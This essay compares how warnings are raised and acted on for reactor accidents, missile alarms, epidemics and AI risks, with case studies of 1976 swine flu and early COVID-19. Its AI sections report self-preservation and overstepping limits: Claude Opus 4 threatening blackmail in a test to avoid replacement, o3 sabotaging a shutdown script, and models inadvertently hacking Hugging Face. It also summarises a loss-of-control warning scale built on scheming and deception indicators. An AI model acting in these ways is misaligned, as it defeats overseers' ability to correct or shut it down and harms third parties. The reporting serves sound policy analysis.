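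Officials use the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale for a different purpose, to tell the public how serious an event was. It runs from 0 to 7, and each level is about ten times as severe as the one below. Three Mile Island was rated 5, and Chernobyl and Fukushima were both rated 7. The rating can lag far behind events. Japanese officials first rated Fukushima at 4 and did not raise it to 7 until a month after the tsunami, which was much too late to help people decide when to leave the area.

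Neighbouring countries need a warning too. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet government announced nothing until the evening of 28 April, after monitors at a Swedish nuclear plant had picked up the fallout. By September, governments had agreed on the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. Under the convention, a country that has an accident must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and any state the fallout may reach, but there is no deadline in hours. Countries can choose whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons.

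A duty to report does little good if the regulator mishandles the reports. In 2000 Kei Sugaoka, who had inspected Fukushima Daiichi for General Electric, told the Japanese government that the plant's owner had concealed cracks in a reactor component. Officials gave the owner his name. The public learned of the false records only in 2002, and the owner's president and chairman resigned.

### The missile alarms of 1979 and 1983

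A warning of nuclear attack leaves leaders only minutes to decide, with no committee to consult. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Missile crews went on alert, and fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked directly with the radar stations and satellite operators, who had detected no missiles. The alert ended after about six minutes. Data from a simulated attack had got into the live warning computers, and the air force later moved such tests to a separate site.

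On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite network reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He distrusted the new satellites, had no confirmation from ground radar, and reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with five missiles. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the alarm.

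People dismissed both alarms after comparing them with evidence from a separate source. The 1979 officers had a solid check because the radars did not depend on the faulty computer. Petrov's check was weaker. Radar could not yet have detected any missiles, so he relied partly on a guess about American strategy. Petrov's superiors would also have had to believe the alarm before anyone launched a missile, and historians can't say how close the two countries came to war.

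### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose that 1 signal in 100 is real, that the system catches 90% of the real ones, and that 5% of the others also trigger an alarm. For 10,000 signals:

| | Signals | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 100 | 90 |
| Not real | 9,900 | 495 |
| Total | 10,000 | 585 |

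Of the 585 alarms, 90 (about 15%) are real. The rest are false, even though the system rarely misclassifies a signal.

A stricter system would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real dangers. If it caught 70% of real dangers and raised an alarm for 1% of other signals, 41% of its alarms would be real, and it would miss 30 dangers in every 100 instead of 10. A second check can do better. If every alarm in the table went to an independent team with the same error rates, 81 real alarms and about 25 false ones would remain, so 77% would be real. As with backup generators, this works only if the two checks do not share a weakness, such as relying on the same faulty satellite data.

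An alarm is far less likely to be genuine when it warns of a missile attack. If only 1 signal in 10,000 were real and the error rates stayed the same, about 1 alarm in 560 would be genuine. Petrov's scepticism was therefore reasonable even without taking the number of missiles into account.

A warning with only a 15% chance of being right can still justify action. By the expected-value rule, a precaution is worthwhile if the loss it would prevent is more than about 6.7 times as large as the expense and harm it causes. Testing travellers for a dangerous virus easily meets that standard, but launching missiles does not, because a mistaken launch would start a nuclear war. Health officials should therefore often respond to weak signals, while nuclear commanders need extremely strong ones before launching.

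### How AI warnings become public

AI developers and researchers have several ways to raise an alarm, and until recently the law set no deadline for any of them. Open letters are the most visible. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published one calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. It gathered more than 30,000 signatures, but no leading company paused.

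In a letter of August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies made a narrower claim, warning that organisations had only months to prepare for cyberattacks using AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They named hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. The letter followed an incident in July in which OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The day before the letter, OpenAI reported that it could have reacted sooner, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) recounts. The signatories know the technology well, but several of them also sell tools to defend against such attacks or build the models that attackers may use.

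Developers publish more detailed evidence in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model and what they found. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 described a fictional scenario in which the model received information that engineers planned to replace it and that one of them was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs of one version of the scenario. Such detail is more useful than a general expression of concern because other researchers can examine the scenario and try it on other models. But the company chooses what to include and usually publishes the card when the model goes on sale, which is late for a warning.

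Employees may know things that their company does not disclose. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing put at risk shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the requirement after a public outcry. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws were too narrow. Those laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the employees involved nothing illegal.

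California addressed part of this problem in 2025 with a law known as SB 53. It protects employees responsible for safety who report a catastrophic danger, and requires large AI developers to offer an anonymous internal channel for reports. Developers of the most powerful models must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office. These include deaths or injuries from loss of control of a model. They also include cases where a model deceives its developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, even if no one has been hurt.

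New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has a shorter deadline. The table compares the main rules.

| Field | Rule | Who must tell whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health | International Health Regulations | A government tells the WHO | 48 hours to assess an urgent event, then 24 hours to notify |
| Reactor safety | American emergency rules | A plant tells state and local authorities | 15 minutes after declaring an emergency |
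| Reactor safety | American emergency rules | A plant tells the NRC | 1 hour after declaring an emergency |
| Reactor safety | Early notification convention | A government tells affected states and the IAEA | "Forthwith" |
| AI | California's SB 53 | A developer tells the state | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| AI | New York's RAISE Act | A developer tells the state | 72 hours |
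| AI | European Union's AI Act | A developer tells the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code suggests 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

California's ordinary 15-day deadline lets officials study an incident afterwards but is too slow to help them contain it. It would be useless to a health ministry facing an outbreak that doubled every three days, which would grow 32-fold in that time. The 24-hour rule is better suited to emergencies, but it applies only once a developer has recognised a danger to life. Health officials face a similar difficulty with a new disease, but they have a checklist they can apply to vague early evidence.

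Sanctions also differ across the three fields. The NRC can fine a utility or close its plant, but the WHO cannot penalize a government that hides an outbreak. California can fine an AI developer up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for the largest companies.

### Warning levels for loss of control

AI has no equivalent of the WHO's emergency declaration. In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology proposed a scale that could support one. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for an attack. Analysts list in advance the signs that would precede the event (indicators), then record each documented case of one (an indication).

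Their seven indicators are:

- scheming (secretly pursuing unintended goals)
- deception
- manipulation of users or operators
- attempts to avoid shutdown or correction
- unauthorised acquisition of resources, such as computer access
- competent pursuit of a wrong goal that happened to work in training
- gradual loss of safe behaviour after release

The level depends on where these behaviours appear, how often, and how many occur together.

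| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, white | No indications in research, testing or ordinary use |
| 1, green | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, yellow | Several studies agree on the same indicator, or isolated incidents occur in ordinary use |
| 3, orange | Repeated incidents follow a consistent pattern, two or more indicators appear together, or the behaviour becomes more frequent or sophisticated |
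| 4, red | Incidents are widespread, three or more indicators appear in one case, and there is strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| 5, black | Controls and containment have failed, corrections do not work, and there is harm on a large scale |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues decline to state the current level, but their evidence rules out the two lowest levels, because they report that all seven indicators have appeared and that some cases came from ordinary use. The strongest evidence comes from experiments. For example, Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 trials. Clearer instructions that shutdown took priority reduced the sabotage but did not eliminate it in every model.

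Other evidence is much weaker. The report counts insecure code as a case of pursuing the wrong goal, citing a study that found weaknesses in about 12% of more than 7,700 AI-written files. Human programmers also write insecure code, and a model can do so while remaining under human control. A definition this loose could cause false alarms by raising the warning level over ordinary faults.

The step from level 3 to level 4 matters most. According to Verma in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), it depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. But most of the criteria for level 4 don't measure this. A company might still be able to switch off a model that had concealed its actions and caused a measurable loss. A direct test of whether operators could stop the model and restore a safe version would fit the stated purpose better.

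Nobody has the authority to announce that AI has reached level 3 on the scale, and no company or government has to do anything if it does. By contrast, the WHO's Director-General can call a committee, declare an emergency and face criticism for the decision. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also note that models may already be widely used by level 4, and may act too quickly for people to respond. The scale would therefore be most useful if governments attached specific duties to levels 2 and 3.

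### The cryptography warning of December 2026

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had to warn the public about a danger without explaining how to cause it. Researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the American government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when, according to their joint statement of 5 December (Anthropic, 2026).

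The public learned of the discovery in pieces. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of sensitive American systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. In its notice, the NSA said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" and called this a significant threat (quoted in Tsai, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, 2026). The same day, the NSA and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

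These messages are compatible. Adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, so a file that must stay secret for ten years is in danger if a practical attack is five years away. But the notice did not identify the weakness, so people guessed. Two days before the notice, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the notice to that work. The joint statement later said that the two were unrelated and that the new weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards. A reader who had accepted the link could have concluded that the weakness was in the new standards and delayed the change the NSA was recommending.

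*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged, while shares in cybersecurity companies soared. One American official felt the need to say, "People don't need to hoard food."

The joint statement cleared up some of the confusion. It said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and that both companies would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned. It left out the methods and the exact dates of discovery. The companies also restricted access to the findings and said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop such attacks.

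There is a good case for this secrecy, because a published method would help attackers at once, whereas replacing cryptography across banks, hospitals and governments takes years. In July, by contrast, Anthropic had openly described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that those findings did not affect any system in use. It is sensible to base disclosure on whether attackers could exploit a finding, and security researchers have long done something similar with software flaws.

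Secrecy means that outsiders have to take the warning on trust. British officials confirmed that the discovery was real and saw no immediate threat, which is somewhat reassuring, but independent cryptographers could not examine the result. No public rule determined who would be told first. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that the companies had committed to acting responsibly in the White House Accord, which six AI companies signed on 29 September. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord's commitments as voluntary. An AI company that finds a dangerous weakness in the world's cryptography can choose which government to tell, whereas a government that finds a dangerous outbreak must inform the WHO, which can alert other countries.

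### Who pays for a false alarm

People report threats less readily when they will suffer for a false alarm. In public health, much of the harm falls on the country that reports, even if the alarm is genuine. A plague outbreak in the Indian city of Surat in 1994 killed about 50 people, and lost trade and tourism cost India roughly 2 billion dollars. Under the International Health Regulations, governments are supposed to avoid unnecessary travel and trade restrictions, but many impose them anyway, which gives the next country a reason to delay reporting.

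Officials can lose credibility for a correct warning if the worst case does not happen, as the WHO did after it declared an emergency over H1N1 influenza in 2009. Governments bought large amounts of vaccine, the pandemic proved milder than many had feared, and a Council of Europe inquiry accused the WHO of exaggerating. The declaration was hardly a false alarm, since the virus killed well over 100,000 people.

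The utility loses money when a reactor is shut down needlessly, and residents bear the burden of a needless evacuation. In January 2020 a worker running a routine test mistakenly sent an emergency alert about the Pickering nuclear plant to phones across Ontario. Officials took almost two hours to send everyone a correction. Orders for iodine tablets, which protect the thyroid from one form of radiation, rose from a few hundred a month to tens of thousands in two days. A mistaken response to a missile warning could kill millions of people, most of whom had no part in the decision.

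The consequences of a warning about AI depend on who gives it. An employee may lose a job or shares, and a campaigner who predicts a disaster that doesn't happen loses credibility. A company may have to delay a product, but it can also benefit, because calling its model dangerously capable is also a way of telling customers that the model is powerful. Outsiders may lose money too, as cryptocurrency investors did in December. Since a developer can gain or lose from an alarm, both its warnings and its reassurances need an outside check.

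### How scientists publicised three earlier dangers

A reporting rule covers only dangers that officials already recognise. Scientists who discover a new one have to persuade people that it exists. In the second part of their study, Schoch-Spana and colleagues examined how scientists had done this for nuclear winter, bioterrorism and climate change. In April and May 2018 they interviewed 20 people, seven about nuclear winter, seven about bioterrorism and six about climate change. Most of them had helped to identify one of these dangers or bring it to public attention.

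The nuclear winter researchers had good timing, because environmentalists and the campaign against nuclear weapons had already prepared the public for the idea that a war could ruin the planet. The theory also gave neutral countries a reason to care. One interviewee remembered a chill among delegates at the United Nations in 1989 as they realised that a war between the superpowers could harm their own countries. But a planetary catastrophe was too abstract for some audiences. An interviewee from the medical community thought people reacted more strongly to the destruction of a city they knew.

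Carl Sagan's fame both helped and hurt the warning about nuclear winter. He presented the theory in *Parade*, a popular magazine, in October 1983, two months before *Science* published the research, so critics could say that the campaign had come before the evidence. His open opposition to nuclear weapons made some people suspect that politics had shaped the science, and the choice of scenarios added to that suspicion. Sagan's team used a 5,000-megaton war as its reference case, and the biologists who wrote a companion paper used 10,000 megatons because they "wished to impress decision-makers". In 1986 two other scientists argued that a nuclear war would cause something closer to a "nuclear autumn". They agreed that the effects would be serious, but the dispute made the whole theory look doubtful.

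The government also discouraged the work. One interviewee said a NASA administrator phoned him the night before a conference and told him not to present his findings. Another lost a Defense Nuclear Agency grant because the research supported the theory. Private foundations later replaced some of this money.

Specialists in bioterrorism struggled to get attention until an attack occurred. One had trouble getting appointments with senior congressional staff until 12 September 2001, when members of Congress began calling. Letters containing anthrax killed five people that autumn, and one interviewee thought they had done more to raise awareness than he had. Simple props had helped earlier, as when William Cohen, then defence secretary, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television to show how small an amount of anthrax could threaten a city. Interviewees also learned to offer a remedy with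 every warning, which one called "hurt 'em and heal 'em", because audiences otherwise accused them of fearmongering.

Confused official messages damaged trust during the anthrax attacks. The health secretary, Tommy Thompson, went on television without knowing enough about the disease and misstated how it spreads. Authorities also kept revising their advice, so they seemed to contradict themselves. Interviewees thought it better to say plainly what was known and what was not. The NSA and the AI companies had a similar problem in December 2026, when each new statement changed what the previous one seemed to mean.

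Climate scientists had to hold the public's attention for decades. James Hansen's team at NASA published evidence of warming in 1981, but newspapers gave it little coverage until Hansen told Congress in the hot summer of 1988 that the greenhouse effect was already changing the climate. Coverage fell once the heat had passed. Early models were crude, and honest scientific disagreements about clouds and solar activity confused the public. Fossil fuel companies then funded efforts to spread further doubt. A study of 224 publications from the 1990s found that conservative American think tanks had tried to discredit the main arguments for climate change in 159 of them.

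Schoch-Spana and colleagues advise scientists to publish in several peer-reviewed journals before they campaign, to involve other disciplines early, and to be open about their values and conflicts of interest. They consider broad agreement sufficient, since waiting to satisfy every critic would delay action too long. They also recommend moderate scenarios over the most extreme ones, which can make people feel helpless.

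The interviews are good evidence of what the scientists believed had worked, but weaker evidence of what did work, because all three warnings became famous and the study includes none that failed or turned out to be wrong. The centre that ran the study also has a link to the bioterrorism case, since it grew out of one that the leading campaigner, D. A. Henderson, founded in 1998. A vivid prop or a trusted speaker can also make a false warning as convincing as a true one.

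Existential risk researchers can follow most of this advice, but they can hardly leave out the extreme case, because they are warning about extinction. They can still present it alongside less severe outcomes.

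## Acting before proof: swine flu in 1976 and COVID-19 in 2020

After a warning, officials often have to decide what to do before anyone can confirm the danger. A disease may spread too far to stop if they wait for proof, but acting at once may waste money and expose people to side effects needlessly. American health officials acted early against swine flu in 1976, and the pandemic never came. In 2020 most Western governments waited until COVID-19 was spreading in their own cities.

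### The outbreak at Fort Dix

In January 1976, many new recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, caught respiratory infections. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. The state's chief epidemiologist bet an army doctor that the camp had an influenza epidemic, according to *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study that the American health secretary later commissioned. The army doctor sent samples to the state laboratory and lost the bet, but some samples contained a virus that the laboratory could not identify. On 12 February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) in Atlanta found that four recruits, including the one who had died, had swine flu.

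The virus seemed to have passed from person to person, and almost nobody under 50 had antibodies to it. Its surface proteins differed from those of the influenza viruses then circulating, and leading specialists believed that a pandemic always followed such a change. They also thought that a related virus had caused the 1918 pandemic.

By March, investigators had found 13 cases and the one death. Blood samples suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught the virus, although *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, by the man who ran the government's infectious disease institute at the time, puts the number at about 200. Nobody found the virus spreading among civilians nearby, in other army camps or abroad. Investigators had good evidence that the virus could pass between people, but little sign that it would spread widely.

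### How a possibility became a national programme

The CDC's outside advisers on vaccines met on 10 March. Most of them later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they had put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they did not compare their numbers at the meeting. They agreed that companies should start making vaccine. Manufacturers grew it in eggs, which they had to order soon to have doses ready by the autumn.

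Russell Alexander, a public health specialist from the University of Washington, asked at what point they would switch from preparing to vaccinate everyone to stockpiling the vaccine. According to a New York Times reporter who was there, nobody answered. CDC staff had already rejected a stockpile because the vaccine took two weeks to give protection, while infected people fell ill within days and air travellers could carry the virus across the country before clinics were ready.

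The CDC's director, David Sencer, then wrote a memorandum that reached the president. It called a pandemic a "strong possibility" and asked for a decision within two weeks. Sencer recommended vaccinating 213 million people in three months, at an estimated cost of $134 million. Officials did have to order the eggs for making the vaccine within two weeks, but they could have decided months later whether to inject anyone.

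The warnings became more alarming as they moved up the government. On 15 March the health secretary, David Mathews, asked how likely a pandemic was, and an official replied, "Unknown." Mathews reasoned that an unknown probability was above zero, and that no politician could tell voters after a disaster that the chance had seemed too small to act on. The same day he wrote to the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976".

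The advisers had estimated nothing of the kind. A million deaths would have required a pandemic and also a virus about as deadly as that of 1918. If the chance of a pandemic was 2%, and the chance that it would be that deadly was also 2%, the chance of both was:

0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500

With 20% for each, it was 4%.

President Gerald Ford met a group of experts on 24 March and asked for a show of hands. Everyone supported the programme, though one later regretted keeping quiet about his doubts. Nobody had invited Russell Alexander. Ford announced the programme that afternoon beside Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the inventors of the two polio vaccines. Neustadt and Fineberg found no political motive, though many people suspected one in an election year. Ford's aides had warned him that he would probably lose support whether or not the pandemic came.

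### Forty million vaccinations and a halt

Insurers would not cover the vaccine's manufacturers, which delayed the programme for months. In August Congress made the federal government liable for any injuries from the vaccine. By then nobody in the world had reported a case of swine flu for six months, but Congress acted because an unexplained pneumonia, later named Legionnaires' disease, had killed people in Pennsylvania and for four days looked as if it might be swine flu.

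Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later, three people over 70 with heart conditions died shortly after visiting the same clinic in Pittsburgh, and nine states suspended their programmes. J. Donald Millar of the CDC pointed out that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 Americans aged 70 to 74 died on an ordinary day. If clinics vaccinated a million people of that age, more than 100 would die within a day by coincidence. Millar was right, but Neustadt and Fineberg criticise the CDC for failing to prepare the states and the press for such deaths.

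In November a doctor in Minnesota reported that a vaccinated patient had Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare illness in which the immune system attacks the nerves and causes paralysis. Other states soon reported cases, and a CDC survey suggested that vaccinated people had a higher risk. The government suspended the programme on 16 December, after more than 40 million civilians had received the vaccine.

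Officials later estimated that vaccination made the illness 11 times as likely. The risk was about 1 in 105,000 for the illness and 1 in 2 million for death, which implies roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths among 40 million people. *Vaccine Hesitancy* gives a similar rate of one extra case per 100,000, but adds that later findings ranged from no proven link to one extra case per million.

Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, argue that this risk would have looked small if the flu had spread. They are very likely right, but the flu did not spread, so even a rare side effect outweighed the vaccine's benefit.

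### The question nobody answered

Neustadt and Fineberg blame overconfidence more than the decision to prepare. Specialists had good observations of only three influenza pandemics, yet some spoke as if pandemics came at regular intervals. Several also saw a chance to show the country the value of preventive medicine. Above all, officials decided more in March than they had to, and in a way that made their decisions hard to reconsider.

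*Reflections*, the closing chapter of the study, returns to Russell Alexander's question. It argues that the advisers should have said in advance what evidence would make them change course and what they would then do. For example, the government could have made the vaccine at once but held back mass vaccination until a second outbreak of a certain size. Without such a rule, Ford had no reason to reconsider in July. As in March, his advisers told him that a pandemic was possible and its probability unknown, although the chance had surely fallen after months without a case.

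Neustadt and Fineberg think the government should have asked its experts for probabilities, but doubt that doctors would have given them. Sencer was proud of refusing to put a number on the danger, because he and many of his colleagues considered such guesses unscientific. Asking doctors what would change their minds was a way to get similar information without offending them.

Waiting for a trigger was also risky. Leading sceptics said they could have planned and vaccinated within two months of a new outbreak, but influenza can spread far in that time. Neustadt and Fineberg accept that some people, somewhere in the world, would have had to die before anyone could be sure that a deadly influenza like that of 1918 had returned.

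A rough calculation shows what a trigger would have added. At the later estimate of 1 death in 2 million, vaccinating all 213 million Americans would have killed about 107 people. A 2% chance of a pandemic that killed 100,000 Americans, about as many as the 1968 pandemic did, amounts to 2,000 expected deaths. By the expected-value rule, vaccinating everyone would have been better than doing nothing if the vaccine prevented more than about 5% of those deaths. But if months without a case had lowered the chance to 1 in 1,000, the expected toll would have been 100, fewer than the vaccine would have killed. Although officials could not have known the vaccine's death rate in March, they could have known that the case for using it would weaken if the virus failed to reappear.

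### What health officials learned from overreacting

Sencer lost his job over the programme in February 1977, and the CDC's reputation suffered. A television science reporter told Neustadt and Fineberg that the CDC had been almost the last federal agency that journalists trusted without question. They feared that the public would accuse it of crying wolf the next time it warned of a real danger.

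Health officials changed their methods after 1976. Until then they had mainly planned for a pandemic after finding a new virus, according to *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*, but in 1978 a standing federal plan followed. When governments vaccinated against another swine flu in 2009, they actively looked for Guillain-Barré syndrome from the start. *Guillain-Barré Syndrome and Adjuvanted Pandemic Influenza A (H1N1) 2009 Vaccines* examines 303 cases of the syndrome and a related condition in seven European countries. Before adjustment, the illness looked 3.5 times as common in the six weeks after vaccination as at other times. The figure fell to 1.9 after allowing for the season and for doctors' reluctance to vaccinate people who had already had the syndrome. In the three countries with enough data to allow for infections as well, it fell to 1.4, a difference that could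 have been due to chance.

Thirty years later, Sencer and Millar, who had run the 1976 programme, still thought it better to overreact than to underreact when lives were at stake. Neustadt and Fineberg's advice is more useful because it doesn't require officials to choose between the two. Ordering vaccine gained time and hurt nobody, but injecting it could not be undone.

### Ten weeks in 2020

The next table shows the early response to COVID-19 by date. The last column covers LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where members of that movement post their research and arguments.

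| 2020 | WHO and American authorities | East Asian governments | Forecasters and markets | The two forums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–23 January | The WHO's committee splits, and the WHO declares no emergency | Taiwan checks passengers from Wuhan (since 31 December); China locks down Wuhan on the 23rd | American shares keep rising | Little discussion |
| 24–31 January | CDC warns against travel to China (28th); WHO declares an emergency (30th); the United States restricts entry from China (31st) | Taiwan bans mask exports (24th); South Korea asks companies to develop tests (27th) | A user of the forecasting site Metaculus posts an early warning (24th) | A post on the Effective Altruism Forum discusses the outbreak (26th) |
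| 1–14 February | CDC admits that its test is failing in some state laboratories (12th) | Hong Kong closes most crossings to the mainland and South Korea approves a commercial test (both 4th); Taiwan rations masks (6th) | The Dow Jones share index closes at a record (12th) | A few cautious posts on LessWrong |
| 15–24 February | CDC still has few working tests | South Korea finds a large cluster in a church and expands testing | The S&P 500 share index closes at a record (19th); superforecasters see a 3% chance of 200,000 cases within a month (20th) | Concern grows |
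| 25–29 February | CDC says spread at home is a matter of when, not if (25th); regulators let more laboratories use their own tests (29th) | Japan asks schools to close (27th) | The S&P 500 is about 8% below its peak (25th) | LessWrong's most prominent call to prepare (28th) |
| 1–13 March | WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic (11th); the United States declares a national emergency (13th) | New cases fall in South Korea | The S&P 500 is 27% below its peak (12th) | Many alarmed posts |

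Several East Asian governments took costly steps in January and early February 2020, when they had few cases or none. Taiwan's officials acted before they had proof that the virus would reach them. Taiwan, with about 24 million people, recorded seven COVID-19 deaths by the end of that year. It also had the advantages of being an island and having learned from SARS in 2003.

Delay was harmful because cases that double every three days grow about fivefold in a week. Britain advised people to avoid unnecessary contact on 16 March and announced a lockdown on 23 March. In November 2025 the country's official inquiry reported modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by July 2020. The figure depends on how people would have behaved in that week, but there is little doubt that an earlier lockdown would have reduced deaths.

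### Scott Alexander on acting without certainty

In *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that journalists and health officials went wrong in February 2020 by treating "probably not a disaster" as a reason to do nothing. He thinks critics misdescribe this as a failure of prediction, since he accepts that the pandemic was hard to foresee. Superforecasters gave a 3% chance of 200,000 cases by 20 March, a total that was reached, and investors with a great deal of money at stake did no better.

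He illustrates this with a survey he ran on a forum about probabilistic reasoning. Some members had paid for cryonics, which means freezing their brains after death in the hope that a future society can revive them. Frequent users, many of whom had signed up, gave the procedure a 12% chance of working, while a comparison group with no interest in it gave 15%. The people who signed up were no more optimistic than the others, but they thought a 12% chance was worth the price.

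Scott Alexander applies the same reasoning to COVID-19. Because Wuhan was already under lockdown, he doubts that a sensible person could have put the chance of disaster elsewhere below 10%. He argues that a 10% chance of a pandemic killing hundreds of thousands of people should have been front-page news, and that a 10% or 20% chance would have justified quarantine and social distancing.

Scott Alexander's best example is the journalist Kelsey Piper, who wrote on 6 February 2020 that the virus probably would not become a nightmare pandemic but still might. She told officials to stop reassuring people, and soon afterwards advised readers to buy essential supplies. Her advice was good even though she thought the worst case unlikely. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci also called for preparation that February. In 2014 she had sounded just as alarmed about Ebola, quoting a CDC projection of a million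 cases, but there were only about 30,000. Alexander does not count this against her, because her point was that Ebola might become a disaster.

The argument is persuasive for cheap precautions such as buying extra food, which people can eat later if nothing happens, but it is weaker as a general rule for governments. The CDC's advisers in 1976 had probabilities of 2% to 20% in mind, close to the range that Scott Alexander considers enough for tough measures, and most people in Washington remembered the resulting programme as a fiasco. Officials who closed schools for every outbreak with a 10% chance of becoming a disaster would have to account for the harm done by nine needless closures for each useful one, and they would need a rule for ending them.

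He also does not show that the experts believed the chance was 10% or more. On 20 February the world had about 76,000 confirmed cases, nearly all in China, where new infections were falling. That helps explain the superforecasters' estimate of 3%, and some experts may have had a similarly low figure in mind for a global disaster. If so, those experts erred in their prediction as well as in how they acted.

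### Were the rationalists early?

Many LessWrong members call themselves rationalists because they try to reason carefully and use explicit probabilities. A popular story in their community is that they saw COVID-19 coming before almost everyone else. Some people cite this story as a reason to trust the community's judgement on other subjects, including AI.

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum has pointed out that the story is hard to find in LessWrong's archive. LessWrong's first post with a COVID-19 label appeared in January, after some North American shops had sold out of face masks. Its author, a self-described "prepper", sounded cautious and recommended vitamins. The next labelled post came on 5 February, three days after the New York Times reported that many leading specialists expected a pandemic.

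The forum's most prominent call to prepare appeared on 28 February, a day after its author published it on a personal blog. On 25 February, the CDC had warned Americans of severe disruption and San Francisco had declared an emergency. The next day, Canada's health minister had advised people to store food and medicine. Yet the post hinted that nobody else was telling people to prepare.

Defenders of the community replied with earlier examples, citing the Metaculus forecast of 24 January, the Effective Altruism Forum post of 26 January and a worried comment from the following day. They also accused the critic of choosing convenient evidence, since many newspapers were still playing down the virus in February. The critic answered with opinion polls, including one by Morning Consult from 24 to 26 January in which 37% of Americans said they were very concerned about the virus spreading in the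 United States. A few worried posts therefore don't show that forum members were unusually worried.

One defender accepted that the polls were much stronger evidence than the news reports. But the same poll also found surprisingly high concern about Ebola and Zika, so some respondents may have been expressing a general fear of disease rather than reacting to the news from Wuhan. Nobody polled LessWrong members at the time, so a direct comparison is impossible.

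Rationalist writing may also have influenced British policy. Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's chief adviser, later said it had helped convince him that the policy had to change. If so, the writing may have saved lives. But this would not show that the rationalists were first, because Cummings was already reading them and may have paid less attention to others with the same message. On 14 March, for instance, the BBC reported that more than 200 scientists had publicly called for stricter measures.

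Some rationalists may have prepared without posting about it. One forum user had heard that community members had decided early whom they wanted to be locked down with. *How we failed*, a retrospective by effective altruists who worked on epidemic forecasting, calls personal reactions in February 2020 "sometimes exemplary" but also criticises the community for overreacting through 2021. Private preparation is evidence of foresight, but outsiders can't check how common it was.

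The answer also depends on what counts as early. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Lessons from covid predictions* argues that a 30% chance of a pandemic would have been too high at the start of January and too low by the end of the month. Someone alarmed on 2 January may have been lucky, but by 28 February it was late to start worrying. The dated record suggests that the forums as a whole were ahead of many newspapers, about level with worried members of the public and well behind Taiwan's government.

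### Gregory Lewis's criticism

Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher with a background in medicine and public health, was heavily involved in effective altruism. In an April 2020 interview on the *80,000 Hours* podcast, he said many effective altruists had been "comfortably ahead of the curve" compared with most people, especially other non-experts, but he criticized much of what they had said since.

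Lewis's first complaint was that they neglected basic epidemiology. For example, several had worked out for themselves why dividing deaths by known cases gives a misleading death rate early in an epidemic. The rate can be too low because some patients counted as cases have yet to die, or too high because doctors miss many mild infections. Lewis was glad that people had understood this, but most textbooks already explained it.

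Lewis was more bothered by overconfidence. Effective altruists criticised the British government for trying to slow the epidemic rather than suppress it, as if its advisers had not realised that people would die if hospitals were overwhelmed. When the government published its scientific advice, Lewis judged that the advisers had been weeks ahead of the discussion among effective altruists. Even if the critics turned out to be right, he thought, it might be only by luck. He also said that the tone of the discussion had driven away people with relevant expertise, some of whom wanted to leave the community.

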